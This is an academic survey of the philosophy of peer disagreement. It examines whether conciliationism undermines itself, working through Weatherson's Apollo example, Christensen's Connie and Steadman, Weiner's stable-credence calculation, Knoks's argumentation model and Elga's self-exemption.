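*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) reprints a short paper that Weatherson had put on his website in 2007. In it he reached much the same objection independently and worked it out with numbers. Two friends, Apollo and Telemachus, are on their way to a baseball game and have heard all the same rumours about whether an injured star will play. Apollo's credence that the star will play is .7, which is the rational credence on their evidence. Telemachus's is .3. The day before, a friend called Adam had persuaded Apollo of the equal weight view, so Apollo moves to .5.

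Tom then defends the right-reasons view, on which Apollo should have stayed at .7. He persuades Telemachus but not Apollo. Apollo regards all four as peers on the question, and they are split two against two, so the equal weight view requires him to lower his credence in that view itself to .5. He agrees that he can no longer assert it, but he intends to keep using it and leaves his credence about the player at .5.

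Telemachus and Tom object with an analogy. Suppose Apollo consults two experts about some other question. Emma tells him that the evidence supports a credence of .5, and Rae tells him that it supports .7. If he is equally confident in the two experts, his credence should presumably be halfway between their figures:

(.5 × .5) + (.5 × .7) = .6

He should have a credence of exactly .5 only if he is certain that Emma is the one to trust. The two theories of disagreement also give him the figures .5 and .7, and he is equally confident in both theories. So by the same reasoning, it is incoherent for him to have a credence of .5 about the player unless he is certain of the equal weight view, and that view implies that he should not be certain of it.

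A defender of the equal weight view might accept .6 and say that her theory has a built-in exception, like the hospital's protocol, and requires something different from people who doubt it. Weatherson replies that this would give up the evidence for the theory. Many people find it intuitive that two peers who disagree should meet in the middle, but nobody finds it intuitive that Apollo should move only a quarter of the way toward Telemachus's figure.

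This reply is weaker than it looks, because the intuition about meeting in the middle comes from examples like the restaurant bill, where neither diner is wondering which theory of disagreement is correct. Even if the intuition is a good guide to those examples, it may be no guide to what Apollo should do once he has started to wonder. Weatherson also argues that the proposal leads to an endless series of further adjustments.

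### The four premises

Elga's and Weatherson's arguments have the same structure. For any theory of rational belief T, the critic assumes that:

1. T applies to beliefs about T.
2. Evidence can make it rational to doubt T even if T is true.
3. Anyone who rationally doubts T must change the beliefs that T governs so as to reflect that doubt.
4. A correct theory of rational belief never makes incompatible demands on the same person at the same time.

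Christensen illustrates the argument with the philosopher who thinks that internalism is true. The arguments for and against internalism alone would give him a credence of .9 in it. Because so many able colleagues disagree with him, conciliationism requires him to lower his credence to .52, and he does. Then he considers that able colleagues also reject conciliationism. The theory applies to itself (premise 1), and their dissent makes it rational for him to doubt it even if it is true (premise 2). This doubt gives him some reason to think he gave his colleagues' opinions about internalism too much weight, so he should raise his credence in internalism above .52 (premise 3). But conciliationism still requires .52, and he cannot have both credences. If a correct theory never makes incompatible demands (premise 4), conciliationism is not correct.

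Critics can take premise 1 from the theory itself, since conciliationists usually put no limit on the subjects it covers. Given premise 1, conciliationism also supports premise 2, because under conciliationism dissent is a reason for doubt even when the dissenters are wrong. Premise 4 is a general claim about what makes a theory correct. Premise 3, however, is not part of conciliationism, nor is it obviously part of what makes a theory correct.

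### Obeying a theory while doubting it

Christensen points to premise 3 when he notes that a philosopher could obey conciliationism while doubting it. Conciliationism doesn't require the philosopher to let his credence of .5 in the theory affect his credence of .52 in internalism, so he can leave both unchanged.

The example of the lightning and the rainbow has the same gap. Elga defines a method as a rule that assigns states of belief to courses of experience. The belief that N is a better method than M is a state of belief, and M might well require it after lightning. But "stop following M and start following N" is an instruction to do something, and it follows from the belief only if people must use whichever method they believe to be better. Without premise 3, or something like it, a theory can be self-undermining without being what Jason Decker calls self-censoring, and neither defect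 amounts to an inconsistency.

Littlejohn makes a similar point about the toasters. A shopper who must buy exactly one cannot buy only X and also only Y, but a thinker can suspend judgment about both conciliationism and whatever else her peers dispute. He recalls the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin's remark that no sound utilitarian ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress with an eye to the common good. The lover can do what utilitarianism requires without having any opinion about it, and people can likewise conciliate without having any opinion about conciliationism.

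Littlejohn also doubts that conciliationism has the defect that worried Lewis, which is a lack of immodesty. A method is immodest if it is the most accurate by its own estimate. A philosopher whose colleagues reject conciliationism has reason to doubt that it correctly describes rational belief, but she need not expect a rival to give her more accurate opinions. If she and a friend calculate different figures for a restaurant bill, she may be unsure whether rationality requires her to split the difference and still expect that doing so will usually bring her closer to the right figure.

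Weatherson argues that a conciliationist who denies premise 3 has no reason left to hold her theory. Apollo's evidence about the player supports .7. When Apollo learns that Telemachus has arrived at .3, he has reason to doubt that .7 is the rational credence. If doubting that a credence is rational gives no reason to change it, Apollo can admit that he may well have misjudged the rumours and stay at .7. The diner who added correctly could likewise admit that she is as likely as her friend to have made a mistake and remain almost certain that each share is $43, even though conciliationism was supposed to rule this out.

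Christensen agrees. He finds it implausible in itself that people may ignore doubts about the rationality of their own opinions. He thinks conciliationists have particular reason not to say so, because their theory depends on some principle that links what it is rational to believe with what one thinks it is rational to believe. He has not found a version of that principle that would support conciliationism without also supporting the inconsistency argument.

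A linking principle that covers doubts about particular pieces of reasoning but leaves out doubts about general theories may be hard to justify. The two kinds of doubt do differ. The diner doubts a particular piece of arithmetic, and she should hesitate about the $43 even if she has never heard of conciliationism. Apollo's later doubt is about a general theory that most people who conciliate have never considered. But both doubts give a person reason to suspect that her credence is not the rational one, and if that is why the diner's doubt matters, it is hard to see why Apollo's should not.

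Weatherson also argued directly for a link. He proposed that nobody is justified in believing something if she knows that she is not justified in believing herself justified. Apollo seems to break this rule, because his only justification for having a credence of .5 about the player is the equal weight view, which he thinks is as likely to be false as true. In a note he added in 2010, however, Weatherson says he has become less convinced of the rule. His case now rests mainly on the point about motive.

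### Treating opinions as evidence

We may be able to motivate conciliation without mentioning doubts about rationality. If two equally reliable thermometers give different readings, we become unsure of the temperature, and we don't need a theory of rational belief to see why. Perhaps the diner should treat her own answer and her friend's as readings from two instruments with equally good records.

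In the afterthoughts to the reprint, Weatherson accepts that his 2007 argument does not refute the equal weight view. He now sees it as an attack on one motive for holding the view, though he thinks the other motives fail too. Following Kelly, he objects to treating the diners as instruments because the diner also has the bill. Her answer supports $43, and her friend's answer counts equally against it. But the figures on the bill also support $43, so her total evidence is not evenly balanced.

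To restore the balance, a defender of the equal weight view has to hold that once the diner has based a judgment on the bill, the bill no longer counts separately. Evidence does sometimes work like this. If detectives know that a suspect was at the scene of a crime, a witness who saw him nearby adds nothing to the case against him. Weatherson thinks this is the best defence available, but he argues that it leads to a regress. If the diner's judgment replaces the bill, she can base a second judgment on the first, and the second should then replace the first, and so on until she has no evidence left. He thinks his argument about Apollo was a version of this regress.

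The regress resembles the one Hume tried to start, and one could similarly reply that nobody has to correct a correction without a particular reason to distrust it. The diner has a reason to set the bill aside for the moment because her friend's answer gives her grounds for doubting how well she has read it. She may have no such grounds for doubting her judgment about what her first judgment is worth. A defender of the equal weight view would still have to explain why evidence must be set aside in some cases and not others, but the regress does not start automatically.

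### Whether premises 2 and 3 can both be true

Littlejohn's second objection is to Elga's claim, in a footnote, that someone who loses confidence in a method should change her method accordingly. He distinguishes two readings of this claim. On the first, anyone who loses confidence in a method ought to stop following it as before. This is too strong, because people sometimes lose confidence in good methods for terrible reasons. If a statistician comes to prefer astrology after a bad night's sleep, that preference doesn't permit her to use it.

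On the second reading, people ought to avoid the combination of losing confidence in a method and carrying on with it unchanged. That is more plausible, but it leaves open which half they should give up. The statistician can satisfy it by recovering her confidence in statistics. To show that a conciliationist must change how she responds to disagreement, Elga also has to establish premise 2, that she ought to have lost confidence in conciliationism.

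According to Littlejohn, the critic cannot consistently hold both premises. Suppose that a person ought to conciliate, and that nobody may act against her own belief about what she ought to do. If this person came to believe that she ought not to conciliate, she would go wrong either by not conciliating when she ought to or by conciliating against her own opinion. So it seems that she ought not to hold that opinion, however many clever people share it. A strict link between opinions about rationality and other opinions therefore suggests that people cannot be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, but premise 2 depends on something close to such a mistake being possible.

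This seriously weakens the argument as a refutation of conciliationism from neutral premises, but it is less clear that it helps the conciliationist. She accepts premise 2 if she thinks that dissent can make it rational to doubt a true theory, and on Weatherson's account she needs something like premise 3 to explain why dissent matters at all. If the two premises cannot both be true, she has more reason to worry than people who accept only one of them. Littlejohn is right, though, that she can choose what to give up, and that conciliationism is only one of the principles that together produce the inconsistency.

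### How much the argument would refute

If the four premises refute conciliationism, they also refute nearly all the rival theories of disagreement, because those theories are modest too. Christensen points out that the argument applies even to mildly steadfast theories. These require only a small change in confidence, but a theory that requires confidence of both .80 and .81 is as inconsistent as one that requires both .5 and .6.

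The argument also threatens Minimal Humility. Suppose someone spends ten minutes thinking about Minimal Humility and accepts it, and spends another ten thinking about the causes of inflation and forms a view. She then learns that many people, most of them smarter than she is, have studied both subjects at length, and that all of them independently reject both of her conclusions. Minimal Humility requires her to become less sure of both her view about inflation and Minimal Humility itself. By premise 3, her doubt about Minimal Humility should weaken its effect on her other opinions, so she should regain some of her confidence about inflation. Minimal Humility forbids this if it requires a definite reduction in confidence. It must therefore be rejected unless one of the four premises is false.

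The problem also arises without disagreement. Christensen imagines someone who has recently adopted a philosophical view and then learns that she has undergone an extremely reliable form of brainwashing designed to produce exactly this view. She also learns that she has taken drugs that make people easier to brainwash while leaving them feeling clear-headed and sure of themselves. Surely she ought to become less confident of the view. But any general principle that explains why is itself a philosophical view that a brainwasher could have implanted.

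Bryan Frances, in *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade* (2010), generalizes the point. Suppose a principle holds that people should withhold belief in a claim under certain conditions. If those conditions could obtain for belief in the principle itself, its defenders face the same objection as conciliationists. Frances thinks that some principle of this sort is probably true, and that this is good reason to think something is wrong with the objection.

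His inference is reasonable, but it does not quite show that every sensible theory has the same problem. A principle that exempts itself does not meet the formula's condition. The right-reasons view also avoids the problem, but its defenders have to accept that the brainwashed philosopher may stay fully confident if the view implanted in her happens to be the one her arguments support. Someone who finds this less implausible than rejecting any of the four premises can accept the whole argument.

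Elga thinks that every fundamental rule or method, whatever its subject, must be dogmatic about its own correctness to be consistent. He uses the requirement's generality to defend the exception he makes for disagreement about disagreement. If he is right, Minimal Humility needs an exception too, and someone who has thought about that principle for ten minutes may remain certain of it even when everyone who has studied the question for years tells her she is wrong.

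## Whether confidence in the theory can settle at a stable level

When Apollo trusted the equal weight view and the right-reasons view equally, averaging their recommendations gave him a credence of .6 that the player would play. He can set his credence in the equal weight view itself the same way. But changing that credence also changes how much he trusts each theory, so the average moves again. Critics have argued that these adjustments never end, or end only when he has given up the equal weight view.

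### Connie and Steadman

Christensen imagines two philosophers who know nothing of the wider debate. Connie thinks hard about disagreement and reaches a credence of .99 in conciliationism. Steadman is equally confident in a steadfast view. They spend a day going through each other's arguments, but neither persuades the other. Connie has judged the arguments correctly, but she has strong reason to think that Steadman is as good at philosophy as she is, so she lowers her credence in conciliationism to about .5.

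Now she has to wonder whether that was right. If conciliationism is correct, it was, but if the steadfast view is correct, she should have kept the .99 that the arguments supported. She is equally confident in the two theories, so she averages .5 and .99 and moves to about .75. But at .75 she again thinks it much more likely that she should conciliate, so .75 looks too high. Averaging with the new weights takes her to about .62, which now looks too low.

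At each step Connie is following a mixing rule. For two rival rules of belief, A and B, and any claim p, it requires that

cr(p) = cr(A) · A(p) + cr(B) · B(p)

Here cr(p) is her credence in p, cr(A) is her credence that A is the correct rule, and A(p) is the credence in p that A recommends.

Matt Weiner showed in a 2007 blog post, which Christensen reports, that one credence satisfies the rule. Suppose for simplicity that Connie and Steadman each start out certain. Conciliationism then recommends a credence of .5 in conciliationism, and the steadfast view recommends that Connie stay at 1. If c is her credence in conciliationism, the rule requires that

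c = .5c + (1 − c)

so 1.5c = 1, and c = 2/3.

Connie's adjustments also converge on 2/3. Each one replaces her confidence c with 1 − c/2, which is on the other side of 2/3 and half as far from it as c was. Starting from .5, she goes to .75, .625, .6875, .656 and .672. She could instead solve c = 1 − c/2 and move straight to 2/3.

The same calculation works for other conciliatory theories. If the theory recommends a credence of w in itself and the steadfast view recommends 1, the stable credence is

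c = 1/(2 − w)

A mild theory that recommends a confidence of .9 leaves her at about .91. If a thousand better philosophers all reject her theory, and it therefore recommends .001, she still ends up slightly above .5. This is because the steadfast view recommends 1 however many people dissent, and its recommendation gets more weight as she loses confidence in conciliationism. That is a good reason to distrust the mixing rule, since overwhelming expert opposition should be able to convince someone that her theory is probably false.

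### Why Weatherson's sequence ends at zero

Weatherson's original argument gave a much worse result for the equal weight view. Apollo's credence in the view has fallen to .5 because Telemachus and Tom reject it, but they think the dispute gives them no reason to raise their own credence from 0. Apollo and the other two now also disagree about how to respond to their first disagreement, so he splits the difference again and moves to .25, then to .125, and so on. Weatherson concludes that the only stable credence is 0.

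The two calculations differ in what they average. Weatherson has Apollo average his latest credence with his opponents' credence, which stays at 0. Weiner has Connie average the recommendations of two theories, and the steadfast theory recommends that she keep her own opinion rather than adopt Steadman's. Steadman's opinion therefore counts against conciliationism only once, in the recommendation of .5, while averaging with his opponents lowers Apollo's credence again in every round.

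In afterthoughts drafted in 2011, Weatherson acknowledges that he had run two arguments together. One is about stubborn opponents. Suppose Apollo has moved to .5 about the player and Telemachus stays at .3. They are still peers with the same evidence, so Apollo should apparently move to .4, then to .35, and eventually to .3. Weatherson thinks it absurd that the equal weight view should require someone to adopt the opinion of any peer who refuses to change his mind, and he doubts that its defenders have a principled reason to apply it only once.

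But they do seem to have one. In a passage Weatherson himself quotes, Elga says people should adopt the credence they would have had, before thinking the question through, on the supposition that they and their adviser would judge it as they did. Supposing the same thing a second time doesn't change that credence. Weintraub makes a similar point in reply to Jason Decker, who thinks the first compromise creates a new evidential situation. She compares splitting the difference again to changing one's mind after rereading the same newspaper. Telemachus's refusal to change his credence might be new evidence if he had rechecked his reasoning in light of Apollo's concession. But he accepts the right-reasons view, so everyone could predict that he would keep his credence whether or not he was right about the player.

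Weatherson's other argument, about equilibrium, gives the same figure as Weiner's. He divides the equal weight view into levels. The first covers disagreements about matters such as baseball, the second covers disagreements about the first, and so on. Apollo's credence in each level should be an average of the recommendations of the two theories one level up. If the steadfast theory always recommends 1, a credence above 2/3 at one level forces a credence below 2/3 at the level beneath. Apollo's credence in the whole view cannot exceed his credence in any of its levels, so it can be at most 2/3. If his credence is 2/3 at every level, his credence about the player should be (2/3 × .5) + (1/3 × .7), or about .57.

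The figure of 2/3 also depends on what the arguments about disagreement support. The right-reasons view recommends that everyone adopt the credence those arguments support. If they decisively favour the right-reasons view, it recommends that Connie have a credence of 0 in conciliationism, and the equation becomes c = .5c, whose only solution is 0. Christensen's example assumes that Connie has judged the arguments correctly, which rules this out.

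### Losing confidence because the theory seems true

Christensen has a different objection, which applies even if Connie can find a stable credence. The mixing rule lowers her credence in conciliationism to the extent that she thinks conciliationism is correct, and raises it to the extent that she thinks the steadfast view is correct. She is aware of this, so she has to reason that she should not be very confident of conciliationism because it is probably true, and that she should have a decent amount of confidence that the steadfast view is false because there is a decent chance it is true. Christensen finds this reasoning fundamentally incoherent.

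Weintraub replies that the oddity is harmless. Connie lowers her credence only because a peer disagrees, whereas a rule requiring people to halve their credence in any claim would be unreasonable. Conciliationism is a theory about disagreement, so naturally, the more she trusts it, the more she should lower her credence in it when a peer disputes it.

This explains why conciliationism recommends .5, but it does not explain why Connie should use that figure in her average. Someone who averages two weather forecasts does so because each figure would be a sensible credence in rain if that forecaster were the one to trust. The corresponding credences in conciliationism are different. On the supposition that conciliationism is correct, Connie's credence in it should be 1, and on the supposition that the steadfast view is correct and conciliationism false, it should be 0. Averaging these gives

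(c × 1) + ((1 − c) × 0) = c

which holds for every value of c. If she averages in this way, she has no reason to leave .5 in the first place.

Christensen likewise attributes the instability to the mixing rule, which closely resembles a principle called Rational Reflection. Conciliationism itself requires only that Connie become less confident after talking to Steadman. But abandoning the mixing rule does not answer the inconsistency argument, which relies only on the weaker assumption that doubts about a theory should reduce its influence on other beliefs.

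### Whether two-thirds is enough

Weintraub thinks Weiner's method can also answer the inconsistency argument. A driver who suspects that her brakes are faulty should check them before she sets off. Similarly, someone who learns that peers reject her theory of disagreement should first settle how far to trust it, and only then use the revised rule to deal with her other disagreements. The original theory no longer applies to those disagreements, so she does not face two incompatible demands.

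However, if the equal weight view is the correct theory of rational belief, it still requires someone who doubts it to move halfway toward her peers' opinions. To avoid this, Weintraub needs a theory that has different requirements for people who doubt it, like the hospital protocol with its exception. Such a theory could be consistent, but it would no longer be the simple equal weight view.

Weintraub also thinks it unrealistic to start with certainty, since philosophical questions are hard and people often change their minds about them. She therefore uses Weiner's more general formula. If the conciliationist's initial credence in the equal weight view is x and her opponent's is y, the stable credence is

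2x/(x − y + 2)

Against an opponent who is certain that the view is false, someone who starts with a confidence of .8 settles at about .57, someone who starts at .7 settles at about .52, and anyone who starts above 2/3 stays above .5.

Weintraub's conclusion about other controversial questions is also less sceptical than that of most writers, who assume that the equal weight view requires philosophers to suspend judgment wherever their peers are divided. Suppose a conciliationist is certain of some philosophical claim P, and an equally able colleague is certain that P is false. If the conciliationist first lowers her credence in the equal weight view to 2/3, her credence in P should then be (2/3 × .5) + (1/3 × 1) = 2/3, which Weintraub says may well be enough for belief.

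Weatherson, by contrast, thinks that a credence of 2/3 in the equal weight view is too low to count as believing it. That seems closer to the truth. Someone about to roll a fair die has a credence of 2/3 that it will land on four or less, but she doesn't believe that it will.

In a 2023 review of Weintraub's paper, Marc Andree Weber raises a more practical difficulty. Real disputes involve more than two people and two theories. Experts on disagreement have long been split into large groups, and they also disagree about related questions. If the question of how to handle disagreement comes first, as Weintraub says, the state of that whole debate matters much more than a disagreement with one opponent. Weber concludes that someone who initially favoured the equal weight view should suspend judgment about it.

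The mixing rule extends easily to any finite number of theories, although Weber sees no obvious way to extend the calculation to realistic cases. If each theory recommends some way of dividing one's confidence among them all, then at least one stable division exists, by a standard theorem about Markov chains. But the result may be less comfortable for the conciliationist. Suppose Connie starts out certain of the equal weight view and meets two peers, one certain of absolute steadfastness and the other certain of a mild theory. The equal weight view recommends a credence of 1/3 in each theory. The mild theory recommends that she keep .8 in the equal weight view and put .1 in each of the others, and absolute steadfastness recommends that she keep a credence of 1 in the equal weight view. Her credence in the equal weight view then settles at about .57 instead of .67.

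Weber also questions whether disagreement should lead people to a new precise credence. Perhaps it should leave them agnostic about which credence is right. He suggests that someone who should be agnostic about whether to be agnostic about a question should also be agnostic about the question itself. If so, doubt about conciliationism would not restore any of Connie's confidence on other subjects.

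### The overconfident forecaster

Even if only one credence is stable, it may not be the rational one. Weatherson gives an example that shows this, although he uses it against a different proposal, that a judgment replaces the evidence behind it. He considers two ways to stop the regress that this proposal might lead to.

The first is to let a judgment replace the original evidence but not let later judgments replace earlier ones. Weatherson sees no motive for this. He imagines someone who knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. She has made mistakes in simple sums before, but she has evidence that she greatly overestimates how likely she is to make them. If she corrects only her first judgment, she will doubt that there are four pieces of fruit. Weatherson thinks she should believe there are four, because her evidence obviously entails it.

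A defender of self-correction can say instead that she should make each correction she has evidence for. She has evidence that she makes mistakes and evidence that she exaggerates the danger, so she should take both into account and end up fairly confident that there are four. She has no evidence of any further bias, so she can stop there.

The second way to stop the regress is to require all the judgments in the series to agree. On this proposal, a rational person makes only judgments that she would still endorse after learning she had made them. Weatherson calls such judgments ratifiable and thinks a 2005 paper by Andy Egan and Elga relies on this requirement.

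His counterexample is a man who predicts baseball games fairly well but is slightly overconfident, and knows it. When his credence that a team will win is x, the rational credence for someone who knows only this about him is

y = x + sin(2πx)/50

If he arrives at a credence of .75, the rational credence is .73, and if he arrives at .25, it is .27. The credence he arrives at equals the rational one only at 0, 1/2 and 1, so those are his only ratifiable credences. Suppose he knows that the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually win, though far from always. His credence that the home team will win should then be high but less than 1, but the requirement forbids every such credence.

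If the forecaster kept correcting himself by the formula, he would go from .75 to .73, then .71, then .69, and drift down towards 1/2, as if he knew nothing about baseball. He would be wrongly treating each corrected figure as a new first guess. He knows only that his uncorrected guesses are overconfident, so he should stop at .73.

Connie makes her second adjustment for a different reason, since she has come to doubt the rule behind her first. But the forecaster's case shows that she cannot defend a credence of 2/3 just by pointing out that it is stable. She would need an independent reason to accept the mixing rule, and Christensen's objection gives her a reason to reject it.

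Weatherson also describes a case in which no judgment is stable. Someone knows that his judgments about a certain sort of claim are usually wrong, and that when he makes no judgment, the claim is usually true. If he judges the claim true or false, he has reason to retract his judgment, and if he makes no judgment, he has reason to believe the claim. Weatherson finds this puzzling but not obviously impossible, since some situations may leave a person with no rational option.

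### A network of competing arguments

In *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*, Knoks asks which pieces of reasoning a conciliationist may rely on when peers dispute both her theory and another of her beliefs. In his example, a philosopher believes in free will and in conciliationism, but her friend Milo rejects free will and her friend Evelyn rejects conciliationism. In the model, her own best thinking supports four conclusions: that people have free will, that conciliationism is correct, that her dispute with Milo is genuine, and that her dispute with Evelyn is genuine. A dispute is genuine if it is neither merely verbal nor based on a misunderstanding.

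Simplified slightly, she follows three rules:

1. If her own careful reasoning supports a claim, she believes it by default, that is, unless something blocks the inference.
2. If she is in a genuine dispute about a claim, she stops relying on her own reasoning about it.
3. She may use rule 2 only if she has concluded that conciliationism is correct.

Knoks first runs these rules through default logic, a system for reasoning with generalisations that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". If the philosopher relies on her reasoning for conciliationism, rule 2 comes into force and, because of Evelyn, forbids her to rely on it. If she doesn't rely on it, rule 2 doesn't come into force, and nothing prevents her from relying on it. So no selection of rules is acceptable. In this logic a claim follows if every acceptable selection supports it, so when there are none, every claim follows.

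Knoks blames the logic for part of this and turns to abstract argumentation theory, which Phan Minh Dung developed in the 1990s. Here one lists the possible arguments and records which defeat which. One then looks for the largest set of arguments that do not defeat one another and that together can answer every attack from outside. In this example the important arguments are these:

| Argument | What it defeats |
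|---|---|
| Her reasoning for free will | Nothing |
| Her reasoning for conciliationism | Nothing |
| Conciliationism is correct and Milo disagrees, so she should set aside her reasoning for free will | Her reasoning for free will |
| Conciliationism is correct and Evelyn disagrees, so she should set aside her reasoning for conciliationism | Her reasoning for conciliationism, the argument from Milo's dissent, and itself |

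The argument from Evelyn's dissent defeats itself, so it cannot belong to the winning set. But it still attacks the case for conciliationism, and no argument in the winning set defeats it, so the case for conciliationism is excluded too. The case for free will is also excluded, because the argument from Milo's dissent attacks it and no argument in the winning set defeats that argument. The philosopher keeps her beliefs that both disputes are genuine and gives up her beliefs in free will and conciliationism.

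These recommendations are consistent, and Knoks concludes that Elga was wrong to think that every conciliatory view contradicts itself. His account still connects the theory to its applications. If the philosopher had learned from an independent source that she should set aside her reasoning for conciliationism, rule 2 would not have taken effect, and she would have kept her belief in free will.

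The model shows that a conciliationist can reason about her own theory by definite rules without being required both to keep a belief and to drop it. But it leaves her without an accepted argument for giving up her belief in free will, because the argument from Milo's dissent is not in the winning set either. A critic can still ask why she should give up that belief when she no longer accepts the theory that made Milo's opinion matter.

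Knoks answers by ranking the philosopher's pieces of reasoning by how confident she may rationally be in each. An argument is only as strong as its weakest part, and it has no effect on a stronger one. She then gives up conciliationism unless she is more confident in it than she is that her dispute with Evelyn is genuine. She gives up her belief in free will unless her confidence in her reasoning for it exceeds either her confidence in conciliationism or her confidence that her dispute with Milo is genuine.

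Suppose someone is more confident in conciliationism than in her reasoning about free will, but gives up both. Knoks imagines her thinking that if conciliationism is correct, she should not trust her reasoning about free will. If it is incorrect, she thinks, her better piece of reasoning has misled her, so it would be safer not to rely on the worse one. He admits that this may seem overly cautious, and it does, since a mistake about disagreement need not make her any worse at thinking about free will.

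The ranking is more of a problem in the opposite case, where she is more confident in her reasoning about free will than in conciliationism. She may then keep her belief in free will even though she accepts conciliationism and is surest of all that the dispute with Milo is genuine. Knoks imagines her reasoning that it would be foolish to give up a view because of one she is less confident in, and he finds this reasoning very intuitive.

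But most people are more confident of their arithmetic than of any theory of disagreement. If the diner who added up the restaurant bill is .9 confident in her sum and .7 confident in conciliationism, then under Knoks's ranking she can ignore her friend's answer. Under the mixing rule, her confidence would drop to (.7 × .45) + (.3 × .9), or about .59, which is most of the way to .45. Knoks avoids the contradiction but gives up the verdict about the restaurant case that made conciliationism attractive.

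## Limiting what self-doubt may touch

Knoks keeps conciliationism consistent by letting the diner ignore her friend. Elga instead leaves the verdict about the restaurant alone and denies premise 1 of the inconsistency argument, that a theory of rational belief applies to beliefs about itself.

### Elga's exemption

Elga defends a partly conciliatory view, on which people should move toward their peers' opinions about almost everything except how to respond to disagreement. The philosopher who accepted internalism would still lower his credence in it from .9 to .52. But when other colleagues attacked the partly conciliatory view, he would keep a credence of 1 in that view. Since he never doubts it, he never has a reason to give it less influence over his other opinions, and .52 is the only credence in internalism it requires of him.

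This looks like special pleading, and Elga answers the charge with another story about magazines. In the story, *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight straight years. A picky reader complains that the editors, who are rigorous about toasters and cars, make an exception for themselves. The editors reply that when they recommend a toaster, they present that recommendation as a good one. They cannot consistently do that while rating a magazine with contrary recommendations above their own, so they have to rank their own magazine first.

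The argument behind the story goes like this:

1. If a fundamental method (one whose use no other method governs or evaluates) ever requires doubt about itself, it gives inconsistent advice.
2. A rule about disagreement is part of a person's fundamental method, and a method is correct only if all its parts are.
3. So a correct rule about disagreement never requires doubt about itself.
4. A conciliatory rule that covered disagreement about disagreement would sometimes require doubt about itself.
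5. So a correct conciliatory rule does not cover disagreement about disagreement.

Elga can therefore say that he isn't asking for special treatment for conciliationism, because steadfast rules have to meet the same requirement. The most extreme steadfast rules, however, meet it without an exception.

Weintraub objects that the editors may not simply rank their own magazine first. In Lewis's original analogy, a magazine is entitled to recommend itself only if it comes out best by the procedure it uses for everything else. Suppose the editors tested magazines as they test toasters, and theirs came third. They could restore consistency by ranking it first anyway, but withdrawing their advice about toasters would work just as well. Conciliationism usually proceeds by counting the opinions of peers, and it does badly by that procedure.

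Weintraub also doubts that a rule about disagreement is fundamental. Basic beliefs need no argument. If the same is true of basic rules, no current theory of disagreement is basic, because defenders of these theories always argue for them at length. This objection is less effective, because Elga's definition concerns what governs the use of a method, not what justifies it.

Consistency is easy to achieve. "Believe whatever the astrologer predicts, and never doubt this rule" meets Elga's requirement as well as his own view does, and so does a much milder conciliatory rule that exempts itself. Two philosophers with rival rules of this kind could each remain certain for ever without being inconsistent. If Elga's argument is sound, it rules out theories that lack an exemption, but it gives nobody a reason to be certain of a particular theory that has one.

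### Reliable or lucky

Christensen accepts that the exemption is not ad hoc, and he thinks it has an advantage, because people who adopt it never have to follow a theory they doubt. But he objects to what they have to think about themselves.

Someone who accepts the partly conciliatory view has weighed complicated arguments for and against conciliation, followed the inconsistency argument, and judged that an exemption is the best reply to it. The same kind of thinking led her to internalism, and she knows she is fallible at it. Suppose she has been right about two out of every three philosophical questions, and colleagues with better records reject the partly conciliatory view. If she stays certain of it, she needs an explanation for why she is right this time.

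Nothing about the topic of disagreement makes her immune to her usual blunders, even if she thinks she is unusually reliable about it. Given her record, she would be lucky to be right where better philosophers are wrong, but she has no apparent basis for being certain that she got lucky and they didn't. She can point out that the arguments really do support her view if it is correct. But the diner who added the restaurant bill correctly can say the same about the total, and conciliationists dismiss that as begging the question.

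Elga could reply that every consistent theory has this consequence, so a critic who dislikes it cannot avoid it by choosing another consistent theory. That reply depends on the other three premises of the inconsistency argument. If one of them is false, a theory can allow doubt about itself and still be consistent, so nobody needs to be certain of the theory.

The exemption also seems to protect the wrong judgment from doubt. Weatherson's example of the fruit basket, in which a woman who has got simple sums wrong before judges that two apples and two oranges make four pieces of fruit, is a problem for Elga too. A theory that takes evidence of error seriously but exempts itself requires her to have some doubt about the sum and none at all about a disputed thesis in epistemology, even though the sum is far easier to judge.

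Weatherson had asked a related question in 2007: if people may hold firm when intelligent friends reject the equal weight view, why may they not hold firm on other questions? Their reasons for a theory of disagreement are no better than their reasons for many of the other beliefs their friends dispute. Elga can answer that consistency requires them to be dogmatic only about the theory. But this gives them a motive to be certain of the theory without adding to their evidence that it is true.

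### Seeing that the theory is true

Even the equal weight view lets people disregard a peer whose answer is absurd. In an example of Elga's that Weatherson discusses, two friends add up a list of whole numbers, and one gets 50 while the other gets 400*e*. Whole numbers cannot add up to 400*e*, because *e* is irrational, so the first friend can tell at once that the second has gone wrong, however good the second friend's record is. Tomas Bogardus, who defended the equal weight view in 2009, thinks that people can also have direct insight into the view's truth, which is a special kind of evidence, and that if they do, they need not give the view up when peers reject it.

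Weintraub allows an exception for claims as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2, but she points out that theories of disagreement, like philosophical theories in general, are not that obvious. Weatherson makes the same point about particular opponents. Thomas Kelly has defended the right-reasons view, and Ralph Wedgwood thinks people may give their own opinions slightly more weight than other people's. They may be mistaken, but neither view is so outrageous that we could dismiss anyone who held it.

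Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, quotes a remark by Bogardus that makes the claim of insight harder to defend. Bogardus says that intuitions about particular cases strongly motivate the equal weight view, and that the arguments for it would lose much or all of their force without them. We may see directly that the two diners should lose confidence, but the equal weight view generalises from cases like theirs to every dispute between peers, and a generalisation can fail even when each example behind it is clear. If philosophers could claim insight into such a generalisation, dualists and utilitarians could presumably claim it for theirs, and conciliationism would seldom require a philosopher to change her mind.

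### Two ways of deferring

John Pittard's "Resolute Conciliationism" (2015) argues that the concern that makes people conciliatory also justifies the exemption. Pittard takes this concern to be deference to the opinions of people as well qualified as oneself. Blessenohl's "Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary" (2015) sets out the argument in detail before attacking it.

Pittard thinks that people can defer to a peer on two levels. They defer on the credence level by moving their credence towards the peer's, and on the reasoning level by not relying on premises that the peer rejects. When two conciliationists disagree about tomorrow's weather, they can do both. But Connie, a conciliationist, cannot do both when her peer Steadman rejects conciliationism. If she lowers her credence in it to .5, she defers to him on the credence level but relies on the assumption that she ought to conciliate,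 which he denies. If she keeps her original credence, she avoids relying on that assumption but does not defer to him on the credence level.

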